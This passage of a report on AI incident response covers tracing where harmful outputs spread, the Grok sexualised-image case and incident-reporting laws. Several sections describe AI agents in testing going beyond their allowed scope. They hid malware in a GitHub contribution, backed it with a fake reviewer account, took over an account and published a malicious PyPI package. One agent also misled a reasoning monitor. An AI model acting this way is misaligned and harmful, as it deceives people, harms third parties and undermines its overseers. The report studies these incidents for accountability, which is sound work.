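An investigator can use the "had read" column to trace the transfer back to the news page, or to trace the page forward to the agents it reached and leave the travel agent alone. A log of only sent messages would miss agents that read the claim in a shared document or in notes saved weeks earlier. The notes need their own identifiers so that somebody can find and delete them.

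Such a log shows what an agent had read but not what caused its decision. The budget agent might have recommended moving the savings anyway because another bank paid more interest. Investigators could run the agent repeatedly with and without the false summary and compare its recommendations.

When the agents belong to different companies, each company may hold only part of the log. The trail continues only if the message carries an identifier that both companies record. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) note in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* that rules for reporting AI incidents similarly can't work if they depend on data that nobody holds. Full logs also contain private information, in this case the customer's balance and diary. A company could store hashes of messages instead of their text, but a hash wouldn't match once an agent rephrased the claim, so the log would still need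 the identifiers of what each agent had read.

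## What did responders need to know in recent AI incidents?

The payments agent in the last example caused harm once, when it moved £8,000, but the news page that led to the transfer could keep causing harm for as long as people and programs read it. Responders need to know early which pattern they face, because it determines how much harm they can still prevent and what evidence to collect first.

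An AI output can do harm when it is delivered, each time it is viewed, or each time it is reused. Working instructions for a weapon do harm on delivery because a single reader is enough. A sexual deepfake harms the person shown again with each new viewer. Malicious code does harm with each reuse, since it does nothing until somebody installs it. This way of sorting incidents is the author's own and doesn't come from an incident-response standard.

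| When the harm happens | What makes it grow | What responders can still prevent once the output is out |
|---|---|---|
| On delivery | Readers who are able and willing to act on it | The reader's next steps, if somebody can identify the reader in time |
| With each view | Viewers, especially people who know the person shown | Later views |
| With each reuse | Installations, and programs built on the installed copy | Later installations, and further damage on machines whose owners get a warning |

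The groups overlap. Making a sexual deepfake of a woman without her consent wrongs her even if nobody else sees it, so some of the harm occurs as soon as the system delivers the image. The bank picture belongs mostly in the second group, but a customer who has seen it does no damage until she moves her money, so a correction that reaches her before then can still prevent the loss.

### Grok's sexualised pictures

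From late December 2025, users of X had Grok, xAI's chatbot, make sexualised pictures, many of them of real people, and Grok posted the results publicly on the network. The main dates were:

- 29 December to 9 January: Grok generated 4.6 million images, the total used by the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit.
- 14 January: X restricted the feature. The separate Grok app reportedly went on undressing people in photographs, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*.
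- 15 January: CCDH checked the 101 sexualised images of children in its sample and found 29 of them still public.
- 22 January: CCDH and The New York Times published estimates of the scale. By then Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States had opened investigations.

CCDH could not review all 4.6 million pictures, so it drew 20,000 at random and judged them with an AI-assisted analysis. It counted 12,995 of them, or 65 per cent, as sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. Applying that share to all 4.6 million gives about 3 million sexualised pictures, or roughly 190 a minute.

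Sample size accounts for very little of the uncertainty. With 20,000 random images, the margin of error is about 0.7 percentage points either way, or some 30,000 pictures out of 3 million. The margin is proportionally much wider for rare images. The 101 images of children scale up to about 23,000, but chance alone could put the true number anywhere from roughly 19,000 to 28,000.

What counts as sexualised matters more. The New York Times (2026) estimated that at least 41 per cent of Grok's posts, or 1.8 million, most likely contained sexualised imagery of women. It counted only women over nine days and chose a conservative method, whereas CCDH counted men, women and children over eleven days, so the two figures are compatible. They differ by more than a million pictures, but either was ample reason for X to restrict the feature.

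A count can also tolerate errors that would be unacceptable in a decision about one picture. Suppose a program catches 95 per cent of sexualised images and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the others (these rates are invented). If it flags 65 per cent of a sample, the true share is

(0.65 − 0.10) ÷ (0.95 − 0.10) = 64.7 per cent

because the misses and the false alarms nearly cancel out. But in a sample of 20,000, the program would have judged more than 1,300 individual pictures wrongly. A newspaper estimating the scale can ignore those mistakes, while a platform that deletes pictures on the program's word can't.

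Neither estimate is a count of victims, because one person may appear in many pictures and some of the people shown may have consented. The figures also leave out views, which add to this kind of harm.

X needed very little of this information to decide whether to restrict the feature. By looking through a random sample of 100 of Grok's pictures, one person could have estimated in a few minutes that between 56 and 74 per cent were sexualised. At 190 sexualised pictures a minute, each hour of delay added more than 11,000. X did not need to know where copies had gone, and it did not need to trace the source because Grok had posted the pictures itself.

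Switching the feature off did not remove the pictures already posted. To remove those, X needed to classify them, because about a third were not sexualised, and then to know where each sexualised picture was stored. CCDH found 29 images of children still public, 29 per cent of those in the sample. If the sample is representative, about 6,700 of the estimated 23,000 were still public the day after X restricted the feature.

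CCDH also found that after X had removed some posts, anyone with the direct link could still open the pictures. A post points to an image file stored at its own address, so deleting the post can leave the file in place. Counting deleted posts as progress would have missed the pictures that were still online. Even inside one company, then, removal requires some spread tracing, and responders need to list image files rather than posts.

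Both estimates cover pictures that Grok posted on X, but leave out copies that people saved and sent to a group chat or uploaded to another site. Someone shown in a picture would care at least as much about those copies. If she has a copy, she can submit its hash to StopNCII, but she first has to learn that the picture exists. X could sometimes have told her. When a user asked Grok to change a photograph that a woman had posted on her own account, X could tell from her post whom to warn.

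### Malicious code and invented reviewers

Outsiders studying Grok had to work from samples. In a July 2026 incident at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which tests advanced AI models for the British government, responders had a transcript of everything the AI had done.

The institute was testing AI agents on a cyber range, a simulated computer network in which each agent had to find a protected piece of data. To measure the models at full strength, it had allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. In the most serious run, which lasted 34.5 hours, the agent used Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. The instructions mistakenly prohibited the intended way into the network, and the permitted methods failed.

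The agent then searched the public internet for terms from the exercise. *UK Cyber Test*, Gooding's account of the institute's technical report, describes how coincidental matches led the agent to two unconnected developers and a real project on GitHub, a site where programmers share and review code. The agent wrongly concluded that a machine in the simulation would download the project's next version. It proposed a change that fixed a real bug but also hid a program for fetching malware.

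Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student in Texas, spotted the trap and posted a warning. The agent denied it and used a second account, supposedly belonging to an engineer in Germany, to agree that the change was clean. Demir told Reuters (2026) that the replies made him wonder whether he was accusing someone unfairly. He ran the code in an isolated environment, asked Anthropic's Claude chatbot for a second opinion, and stood by his warning. The project's maintainer rejected the change.

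Two reviewers who agree are normally better evidence than one, and the agent exploited this. Its fake engineer resembles the coordinated accounts used in influence operations, but two accounts would have provided almost no data for a statistical search for coordination. Demir resolved the question by examining the code, so this is one of the clearer cases in which judging a single artifact worked.

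The institute learned of the incident separately, when its security team noticed data leaving a test machine on the morning of 28 July through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. Staff began reading the agent's activity within minutes and found the proposed change. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), staff stopped all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) reports that the institute also suspended staff access to Mythos 5 and three other models.

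An hour is quick, but it is counted from the alert, and the unsanctioned activity had begun on 25 July. The institute acknowledges that the alert came from general security monitoring, not from a system built to watch the agents as they worked.

Staff then had to find out whether anything similar had happened elsewhere. They reviewed all 122 runs, covering seven models and 212,840 messages, with automated scanning followed by expert reading. They found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

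This review found connections that nobody could have found by judging the malicious code. One agent had left a GitHub access token in a public note. Agents in other runs, which the institute had meant to keep separate, found the token and took over the account, and agents left instructions for one another in a shared code repository. If staff had stopped only the run that set off the alarm, the account and the instructions would still have been there for the next agent. Code from the run that exposed the token also executed in at least 53 temporary environments belonging to GitHub's automatic update service, although Gooding reports no evidence that it got any further.

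To undo the agents' actions, the institute needed to know whom they had affected and where they had left material. It worked with GitHub to remove that material and notify the users the agents had approached, and it contacted other affected people itself. GitHub suspended the fake accounts. One agent had also sent five file transfers under invented names, two of them containing malicious files, and the institute couldn't establish whether anyone had opened them. Its transcripts recorded what the agent sent, but evidence of what happened next would be only on the recipients' computers.

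### Why the agent's own account was a poor guide

Responders who have an agent's full transcript may still need to test the reasons the agent gives in it. Mythos 5 repeatedly described the people it was targeting as simulated. If it believed this, the incident was a misunderstanding. In October the institute and Anthropic each published an investigation that tested this by replaying the run with simulated replies, so nothing reached the real internet.

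*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes the institute's method. A long-running agent periodically replaces the record of its earlier work with a summary. The team took the summary from just before the agent submitted the malicious code and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. With all 16 added, Mythos 5 kept attacking in every replay. When the team also added a section telling it not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 replays. Yet when the researchers asked the same model directly, it usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope.

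Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) summarises replays by Anthropic, which suggest that the timing of an intervention matters. In replays from early points in the run, Mythos 5 began the attack 83 per cent of the time, but only 13 per cent after researchers edited its earlier reasoning to note that real people might be harmed. In replays from the middle or late stages, it stopped by itself 2 per cent of the time, and only 5 per cent when the edited transcript showed that the developers were real.

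Both results come from simulations, so the exact percentages may not hold in real incidents, but both indicate that a team can't count on stopping such an agent by correcting it once it has started. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) argues that the test environment therefore has to prevent harm however the model behaves. Anthropic's newer models began the attack in 0 to 13 per cent of replays, but the institute cautions that they also remark more often that they are being tested, so it is unclear how much of the improvement would last outside a test.

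A filter might have made all of this unnecessary. Anthropic said the safeguards it ships with Claude Fable 5 would have flagged the behaviour immediately, and the institute chose to run without them. Monitors that read a model's reasoning are less dependable. Anthropic tested one on a separate incident in which Mythos 5 also described its surroundings as simulated. The monitor accepted the model's explanation and would have missed the attack.

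### A package that 15 systems installed

In that separate incident, the harm did reach other people's machines. Anthropic had told Mythos 5 it had no internet access, but a configuration error by the company or its testing partner left the connection open (Anthropic, 2026). The model uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public store where programmers get most Python software, and 15 real systems installed it. One of them leaked credentials, which the model used to get into a security company's database.

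The leak came from the security company's automated scanner. Demir had also run malicious code to judge it, and the agent briefly gained control inside his isolated container but got no credentials. Running code to check it is therefore a way of reusing it, and the two cases differed in what the code could obtain from the testing machine.

PyPI removed the package, which prevented further installations but did not help the 15 systems that already had it. Their owners had to learn that they were affected, and the security company had to deal with the exposed credentials.

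Anthropic's search for similar incidents shows that a team can stop looking too soon. Its first scan covered about 141,000 transcripts in which it thought a model could have reached the internet, and found three incidents. In August, while preparing material for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, among transcripts the scan had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million (about 2 per cent) that matched. This search found the four known incidents and no others of similar severity.

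Finding all four known incidents is only mildly reassuring. A search that catches half of all incidents would still find all four about 6 per cent of the time. The known incidents may also have been the easiest to find again, since Anthropic already knew what they looked like. The larger search is much stronger than the first because it didn't begin with a guess about which transcripts mattered.

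### A correct flag that the police never saw

In the OpenAI case, the failure came after detection. In June 2025, OpenAI's systems allegedly flagged a ChatGPT user for conversations about violence. The company says it closed the account and considered going to the Canadian police, but decided that the case didn't meet its threshold of a credible and imminent risk of serious harm. In February 2026, the same person carried out a shooting at a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI contacted the authorities only after the attack.

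This case falls outside the three groups above because the harm did not depend on any ChatGPT output reaching anyone. The conversations were a warning about a person. Tracing copies would not have helped, and a more accurate classifier would only have raised the same flag with more confidence.

OpenAI's staff lacked a reliable way to get from a flag to a decision about whom to tell. This is difficult because attackers are rare even among flagged users, which is also why classifiers are imprecise. If a company flags 1,000 users for violent conversations in a year and one of them will attack somebody, reporting all 1,000 would send police to 999 people who were writing fiction, venting, or unwell but not dangerous. Reporting the ten most alarming users would help only if the attacker were among them. A human reviewer who has the whole conversation can do better than chance, but still has to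 trade off missing attackers against reporting harmless people.

Closing the account also had a drawback, because the company could no longer see what the person was planning. An attacker can carry on without a chatbot or open an account elsewhere. A ban limits the risk to the service, but the people at risk were in a school. How far the law should compel a company to report such cases depends on where legislators set the threshold.

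### Recognise first, or trace first?

One argument for putting recognition first is that a trace needs a starting point. Responders can't follow the copies of a picture until someone has identified it as the problem, unless they record in advance what millions of innocent people send one another. Recognition can also happen before any copy exists, and when the harm happens on delivery, only recognition that early helps. Recognition is often sufficient, too. In the Grok case, a quick look at a hundred pictures would have been enough for the most urgent decision.

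The main argument for tracing first is that evidence of where an output went disappears, while experts can judge a saved picture next month as well as today. Services delete old logs, users delete posts, and when a platform suspends a fake account, its comments may disappear too. Judging content can also take a while, and the agent on GitHub kept pressing the maintainer while Demir checked his suspicions. Unusual spread can alert responders before anyone has judged the content. A team that has identified thousands of harmful items still has to rank them by reach.

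Judging by these cases, the argument for recognition is stronger when one organisation controls the source. X could stop new pictures without tracing any. Anthropic's filters would probably have stopped the attack on GitHub at the first step if they had been on. But a flag is useful only if somebody acts on it, and OpenAI's case shows that responders can't always work out the rest once they have recognised the danger.

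The UK AISI case best supports the argument for tracing first, because an anomaly in network traffic exposed what no content check had. But from the traffic, staff could tell only that something odd was leaving a machine. To learn what had happened, they had to read the transcript and recognise the proposed change as malicious, which took them minutes. Tracing then gave them nearly everything they needed for the repair, including the accounts, the recipients and the other runs.

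Evidence can disappear in every one of these cases, but that doesn't mean a team has to trace an output's spread before judging it. The team can preserve the relevant logs as soon as it suspects a problem, then judge the output, and open the logs only if the judgement calls for it. For the bank picture, the chatbot's maker could preserve its record of that morning's images as soon as the branch manager phones. That exposes far fewer people than a standing record of who forwards what to whom.

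### What each decision requires

Responders usually have to make more than one decision during an incident. The table lists six decisions that came up in these cases and the evidence each one needs. The matching of evidence to decisions is the author's own.

| Decision | Evidence needed | Main source of that evidence | Case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block an output or an agent's action | A judgement that it is harmful, and the cost of being wrong | Output classification, with the prompt or the whole task | Filters that UK AISI had switched off |
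| Withdraw a feature | A rough share of harmful outputs and the rate of production | Output classification of a small random sample | Grok's image feature |
| Remove copies | One confirmed original, and the location of every post and stored file | Spread tracing with hashes and platform records | Pictures still open at direct links |
| Warn victims | Who appears in it, who saw it or who installed it | Source tracing for the person shown, spread tracing for the others | The 15 systems with the malicious package |
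| Notify others | Who is able to act, what they need to find related activity, and how soon harm may come | Account details and transcripts, with a person's judgement | GitHub in July 2026, and the police in the OpenAI case |
| Close the incident | Evidence that a search would have found whatever remains | Complete logs, and tests of the search on known cases | Transcripts that Anthropic's first scan missed |

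Responders can make the first two decisions within minutes, with little or no knowledge of spread. A mistaken block or a feature withdrawn for a day is usually easy to reverse, but a warning to the police about an innocent person is not, so responders should have better evidence before giving one, even when time is short.

Closing an incident is difficult because a team has to show that nothing important is left. Suppose X had checked 300 randomly chosen pictures from the estimated three million and found none still public. About 1 per cent, or 30,000 pictures, could still have been public, because a sample of 300 would miss a problem that common about one time in twenty (0.99 multiplied by itself 300 times is roughly 0.05). To reduce that possible number to 3,000, X would have had to check ten times as many pictures and again find none.

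What it means to close an incident depends on the kind of harm. The owners of the 15 systems could remove the package, replace the leaked credentials and be reasonably sure that the damage had stopped. But a picture can surface again years later from somebody's phone, so a team dealing with one would do better to set a level of new views at which it will stand down, and to leave the picture's hash on the networks' lists so that their software catches later uploads.

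## Do incident-reporting rules take account of spread?

Before a team closes an incident, the law may require it to tell a public authority. These reports could help trace an output's spread, because an authority that heard from the chatbot's maker, the social network and the bank could piece together a route that none of them can see alone. But the main reporting laws in Europe and the United States focus on the harm an AI system has caused, and do little to make a company find out where an output went.

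### Serious incidents under the EU AI Act

Article 3(49) of the EU's AI Act defines a *serious incident* as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four results:

- the death of a person, or serious harm to someone's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU-law obligations that protect fundamental rights;
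- serious harm to property or the environment.

Article 73 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system, usually the company that developed it, to report a serious incident to the authorities of the country where it happened. The current text, which the law firm Osborne Clarke sets out in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), gives the provider 15 days after learning of the incident, or 10 if someone has died. The limit is two days if the incident disrupted critical infrastructure or was a *widespread infringement*.

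The Act comes closest to measuring spread in its definition of widespread infringement. The term means a breach of EU law that harms the collective interests of people in at least two member states besides the one where it began, or the same kind of breach by one operator in at least three member states at once. Because the definition counts countries, a breach that harmed ten million people in Germany alone could not qualify, but one that began in Germany and harmed far fewer people in France and Spain could.

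In September 2025 the European Commission published draft guidance on these duties, *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025). A widespread infringement triggers the two-day limit only if it is also a serious incident. A company has to report a breach of fundamental rights only if the interference is significant and "on a large scale", and it should generally weigh the scale and scope of the harm when judging seriousness. So a company has to know how far a harm extends before it can tell whether to report and how quickly, but the draft doesn't include a method for finding out. If the company doesn't know where the incident happened, it can report to the country where the organisation using the system does business.

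The draft's examples suggest why it does not treat this as a difficulty. They include a recruitment system that rejects candidates because of their ethnicity, and a credit-scoring system that marks down people from certain neighbourhoods. The organisation using such a system normally has a record of everyone it rejected, so it can count the people harmed from its own files. The chatbot's maker has no such record of who saw the bank picture.

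Article 73 has applied since 2 August 2026, but it probably binds few companies yet. It covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and policing, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as toys and lifts. Even then, a general chatbot that makes pictures will not be high-risk unless its maker intends it for one of the listed uses. The bank picture would therefore not trigger Article 73, however many people saw it.

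The Act does more to preserve evidence. A provider must tell the authorities before it investigates in a way that alters the system and so might affect a later evaluation of the causes. Under the Commission's draft, changing log files may count as such an alteration. From 2 August 2026, the July 2026 amendments also let the AI Office, which is part of the Commission, order some companies to keep data. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the Office now supervises AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, as well as those inside the largest online platforms. The Office will receive the serious-incident reports for these systems, and national authorities must notify the Commission of the rest. One body could therefore notice that several reports have the same cause, if the companies describe the cause in enough detail.

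### The code for general-purpose models

Article 55 of the Act separately requires companies with the most capable general-purpose AI (GPAI) models to report serious incidents. They can show that they comply by signing the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), a different document from the code on marking AI output.

The code sets the same deadlines as Article 73 for critical infrastructure (two days) and deaths (10 days), and gives companies 15 days for the other harms. It adds a five-day limit for a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the theft of a model's weights. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists nine items that a company has to report as far as it knows them. They include the dates, the harm, the victims or affected group, the chain of events, the outputs that led to the incident, and any related patterns from the company's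 monitoring. No item covers how many copies were made, how many people saw them or where copies remain. A company could describe spread under the chain of events, but its report would be complete without it.

Companies must update an unresolved report at least every four weeks and file a final one within 60 days of resolving the incident. An incident counts as resolved once the company has taken measures to repair the harm, "if possible", and to assess and reduce the wider risk. If a chatbot's maker had repaired its filter and judged that it could do nothing about copies on other companies' services, it could arguably treat its incident as resolved while the picture was still circulating.

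The code does list reach among the features that can make a risk worse, along with speed, chain reactions and irreversibility, but it means the reach of the model rather than of a single output. A picture from a model with 500 million users can reach far fewer people than one from a much less popular model.

Signatories may still learn of an output's spread from outside sources. They have to watch media reports, research papers and incident databases, and give users and other third parties a clear way to report incidents, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). In the case of the bank picture, the chatbot's maker might first hear of the spread from a journalist.

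### California and New York

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier models (the most powerful general-purpose ones), uses much higher thresholds. Its *critical safety incidents* include harm from a catastrophic risk, defined as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The theft of a model's weights counts only if it leads to harm, such as an injury. Developers have 15 days to report an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, but must alert an authority such as the police within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

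The report need only give the date, the reason the event qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of the model. None of these items concerns spread. Even a bank run that cost several billion dollars would be unlikely to qualify, because the catastrophic risks in the law involve a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, committing serious crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

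New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, builds on California's framework and is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. It gives large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident after determining that one occurred. A shorter deadline gets a warning out sooner but leaves a company less time to find out how far the damage extends.

| Rule | Who has to act | Time limit | Does it measure spread? |
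|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | 2, 10 or 15 days | By country, for the two-day limit |
| EU code for general-purpose AI | Signatories with the most capable models | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | Only through the affected group and chain of events |
| SB 53 | Frontier developers | 15 days, or 24 hours for imminent danger | No |
| RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | 72 hours | Not as a trigger |
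| Take It Down Act | Platforms that host users' posts | 48 hours | It requires a search for identical copies |

### Copies under the Take It Down Act

The Take It Down Act, a US federal law of 2025, is the only law in the table that deals directly with copies, though it requires removal rather than reporting. Someone whose intimate picture, real or AI-made, appears on a platform without their consent can ask the platform to remove it. The platform must do so within 48 hours, and must also make reasonable efforts to find and remove any known identical copies.

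The person shown still has to do part of the tracing, because her request must contain enough information for the platform to locate the picture. Each platform has to look for copies only on its own service. If the same picture is on five networks, she has to find it on each one and send five requests, unless the networks share hashes through a service such as StopNCII.

If "identical" means that every pixel has to be the same, the duty might not cover a copy that the network itself has recompressed. A platform that already matches perceptual hashes could find such copies with little extra work, which would go beyond what a strict reading requires. The Act doesn't require platforms to count viewers or warn anyone who has seen the picture.

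The EU's July 2026 amendments to the AI Act address the same harm by banning AI systems that make realistic intimate pictures of identifiable people without their consent. The ban applies from 2 December 2026. According to Orrick, it also covers systems that lack effective safeguards and for which such pictures are a foreseeable and reproducible result. The ban could stop a system like the one behind Grok's sexualised pictures from producing more, but it does nothing to locate the pictures already in circulation. Victims would benefit from having both the ban and the American duty, which covers existing copies but doesn't stop the tool from making new pictures.

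### Testing criteria on ten incidents

Whether reporting criteria catch the incidents that matter is an empirical question, and Gomez and colleagues could find no earlier work that tested it on real cases. They started with 27 features that other rules use, from AI, public health, finance and cybersecurity, and reduced them to eight criteria:

1. *Causation.* Did AI help to cause the harm?
2. *Scope.* Does an existing exclusion apply, such as one for military use?
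3. *Immediate escalation.* Did a model help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did its weights leak, or did its developer lose control of it?
4. *Pattern.* Does the incident share a root cause with others in a set period? If so, assess them together.
5. *Harm.* Has a recognised kind of harm reached level 4 (severe) or level 5 (catastrophic)?
6. *Cross-border propagation.* Does containing the incident require countries to work together?
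7. *Irreversibility.* Does permanent damage in one country affect others?
8. *Near miss.* Has a narrowly avoided incident exposed a weakness in other systems or countries?

An incident can have three outcomes. "Escalate" means that countries need to coordinate, "alert" means that they should share information or offer support, and "discard" means that no international response is needed. An incident escalates if it meets the third criterion, or if its harm is at least severe and crosses borders.

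Gomez and colleagues then worked through ten incidents, changing details such as the number of countries affected to see when the outcome would change. They escalated five, issued alerts for two and discarded three:

- *Escalated:* a Chinese-linked group's use of Claude Code for espionage; Grok's sexualised pictures; psychological harm from conversations with chatbots; a set of influence campaigns that Russian military intelligence funded; and the Pravda network's attempt to influence chatbots.
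- *Alerts:* an exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, from which researchers obtained about 1.5 million access tokens; and a coding agent that publicly targeted a programmer who had rejected its work.
- *Discarded:* an alleged plot in India to use the poison ricin, in which nobody had confirmed a role for AI; military targeting systems, which fell under an exclusion; and OpenAI's flag on the future Tumbler Ridge attacker.

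The last of these failed the causation test, because AI could have been used to detect the attacker but had not caused the attack. That test is reasonable for a scheme for coordination between countries, but a national reporting law that used it would miss every case in which a company correctly recognises a dangerous person and tells nobody.

The criteria worked best for sudden, severe events in which AI plainly played a part, such as the espionage case. Gomez and colleagues also escalated the Grok pictures and the psychological harm, after assessing each as a group. Those decisions are hard to reconcile with the severity scale, because neither case reached level 4 in any single category of harm. Both reached level 3 in several categories, but the scale has no way of combining them, so the outcome depended on the researchers' judgement that the combined harm was severe. The Pravda case also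 relies on NewsGuard's disputed audit of chatbots.

Assessors may well disagree about severity. In a pilot for the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two experts read the same reports of ten incidents and independently rated the harm in each. Their agreement was 0.31, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. It was higher, at 0.56, when they sorted the incidents by the AI Act's risk levels, though ten incidents are too few to make that figure precise.

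The study by Gomez and colleagues is small, and they acknowledge that other assessors might have decided some cases differently. They chose the ten incidents to cover different kinds of risk, so five out of ten doesn't mean that half of all AI incidents need an international response. They applied their own criteria to the incidents, and they based their conclusions about the AI Act and SB 53 on the laws as they stood in April 2026, before the July amendments. The study is good evidence that certain gaps exist, but it doesn't measure how often incidents fall into them.

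### Harms that add up

The clearest gap is that the laws apply to incidents one at a time. A single Grok picture might score 2 or 3 for severity, while Gomez and colleagues rate the millions of pictures together at 4 or 5. SB 53's thresholds apply to "a single incident", with no provision for adding smaller ones together. The EU code lets a company put several similar serious incidents into one report, but each must already be serious, so this reduces paperwork but doesn't increase the number of incidents reported.

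European financial firms work under a stricter rule. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which covers failures in their computer systems, requires them to group incidents that share a root cause. Suppose a faulty update causes 12 separate outages at a large bank, each affecting 9,000 different customers. No single outage comes near one of DORA's thresholds, 100,000 affected clients, but together they affect 108,000.

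DORA also has thresholds for the share of users affected (10 per cent), the duration (24 hours), the number of EU countries (two) and the cost (€100,000). A bank can check all of these against its own records. Gomez and colleagues prefer this approach to those of the AI Act and SB 53. The AI Act refers to fundamental rights, which a developer can't readily measure in its data, and SB 53's thresholds of 50 casualties and $1 billion leave out moderate harm. Their example is a breach that affects 10,000 users and causes documented psychological harm. DORA wouldn't cover the fake queue, though, because the bank's computers never failed.

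Grouping incidents by cause is also different from tracing spread. Grok's millions of pictures were separate outputs of one system, and xAI could count them in its own records. The bank picture is one output with many copies on other companies' services. A rule that groups incidents by root cause would still treat it as one incident, however many copies it had. Elsewhere, Gomez and colleagues do take account of spread. They count the affected population as part of severity and consider how fast and by what route an incident spreads when it crosses borders, but somebody would still have to collect those facts.

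### Who sees the hazard and who sees the harm

A rule that requires a report only after confirmed harm works only if the company that must report can see the harm. Gomez and colleagues describe a *detection asymmetry*, in which AI developers have nearly all the early evidence of a hazard and other people see what follows. Suppose a model gives a user working instructions for a biological weapon. The developer has the conversation but doesn't know whether the user has started to build anything. A hospital may later see the patients without knowing that a chatbot was involved. The developer can't tell whether it has to report yet, and it has less reason than anyone to volunteer the information, which Gomez and colleagues take as an argument for compulsory reporting.

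Public health authorities solved a similar problem by naming certain events in advance. Under the World Health Organization's rules, countries must report even a single case of smallpox. Gomez and colleagues' third criterion does the same for weapons assistance, leaked weights and loss of control. They argue that reporting before harm is justified when there is little time to intervene, when severe and irreversible harm is otherwise likely, and when nobody can see both the hazard and its result.

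By their reading, the only trigger in the current laws that works without confirmed harm is SB 53's provision on models that deceive their developer to get around its controls. The EU code's five-day rule for stolen weights seems to work that way too, though only for companies that have signed the code.

Developers' logs can also fail to reveal an incident. Intelligence services, journalists and independent auditors found the Russian influence campaigns, and Gomez and colleagues conclude that even complete sharing of data between AI companies would not have revealed them. This isn't true of every campaign, since OpenAI has found some influence operations through its own accounts and logs. A reporting system therefore needs to take evidence from people outside the AI companies, who may know of a campaign before they know that AI is part of it.

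### Standing conditions

All of these rules, including Gomez and colleagues' own criteria, assume that an incident is an event, but some harms have no beginning or end to report. Gomez and colleagues call continuing, low-level harms across a large population *standing conditions*. Their main example is psychological harm from long use of chatbots. They cite OpenAI's estimate that about 0.07 per cent of weekly ChatGPT users, some 500,000 people, show signs of psychosis or mania. They also cite a study of 1.5 million Claude conversations, in which fewer than one in 1,000 had a severe potential to disempower users by weakening their judgement or control. That share rose between late 2024 and late 2025.

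Neither output classification nor spread tracing works well when the harm comes from a months-long conversation as a whole. Each reply may be kind and harmless, so a reviewer may find no single one to condemn, and there are no copies to trace because the conversation never left the chat window. Treating this kind of harm as an incident doesn't help either, because it is always present and always international, so a trigger would either be on permanently or never go off.

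Gomez and colleagues propose watching the rate of a harm instead. A bank's fraud team already works this way. It expects some fraud every week and escalates when losses exceed a set tolerance. Under the same principle, an AI company would report a sudden jump in a harm, a sustained rise, or a level above an agreed limit. This is a third kind of monitoring, beside judging outputs and tracing where they go, although that comparison is this report's own.

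Suppose a company checks a random million users each week and normally finds 700 who show signs of psychosis or mania. Chance alone would usually keep the weekly number within about 50 of that. A week with 1,000 would be far outside that range, and the company should find out what had changed, perhaps a new version of the model that agrees more readily with delusions. It could report the rise without sharing any conversations.

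The measurement is harder than this suggests, because a classifier would have to count the cases. Suppose it catches 90 per cent of real cases and wrongly flags 0.5 per cent of other users. In a normal week it would flag about 5,630 people, of whom only 630 would be real cases. If real cases rose from 700 to 1,000, it would flag about 270 more people. That increase is large enough to notice, but a drift in the false-positive rate from 0.5 to 0.53 per cent would produce a slightly larger one with no change in anyone's health. The company would need to have people recheck a sample regularly and to run the old and new classifiers side by side at each update.

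Companies also have to agree on what they are counting. OpenAI counts signs of psychosis and Anthropic counts disempowerment. These categories overlap but differ, so nobody can add the figures together or use them to compare the two companies. For this reason Gomez and colleagues put standard categories first, continuous measurement second and tolerances third. The figures published so far are occasional snapshots. If regulators skipped the first two steps, each company would in effect choose its own normal level.

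A baseline records the usual level of harm, which may already be too high. If a chatbot was harming 500,000 people a week when measurement began, a rule triggered only by increases would allow that number to continue indefinitely. Regulators would also need a fixed ceiling. Monitoring cannot determine where to set it, because that depends on how much harm from an otherwise useful product is acceptable.
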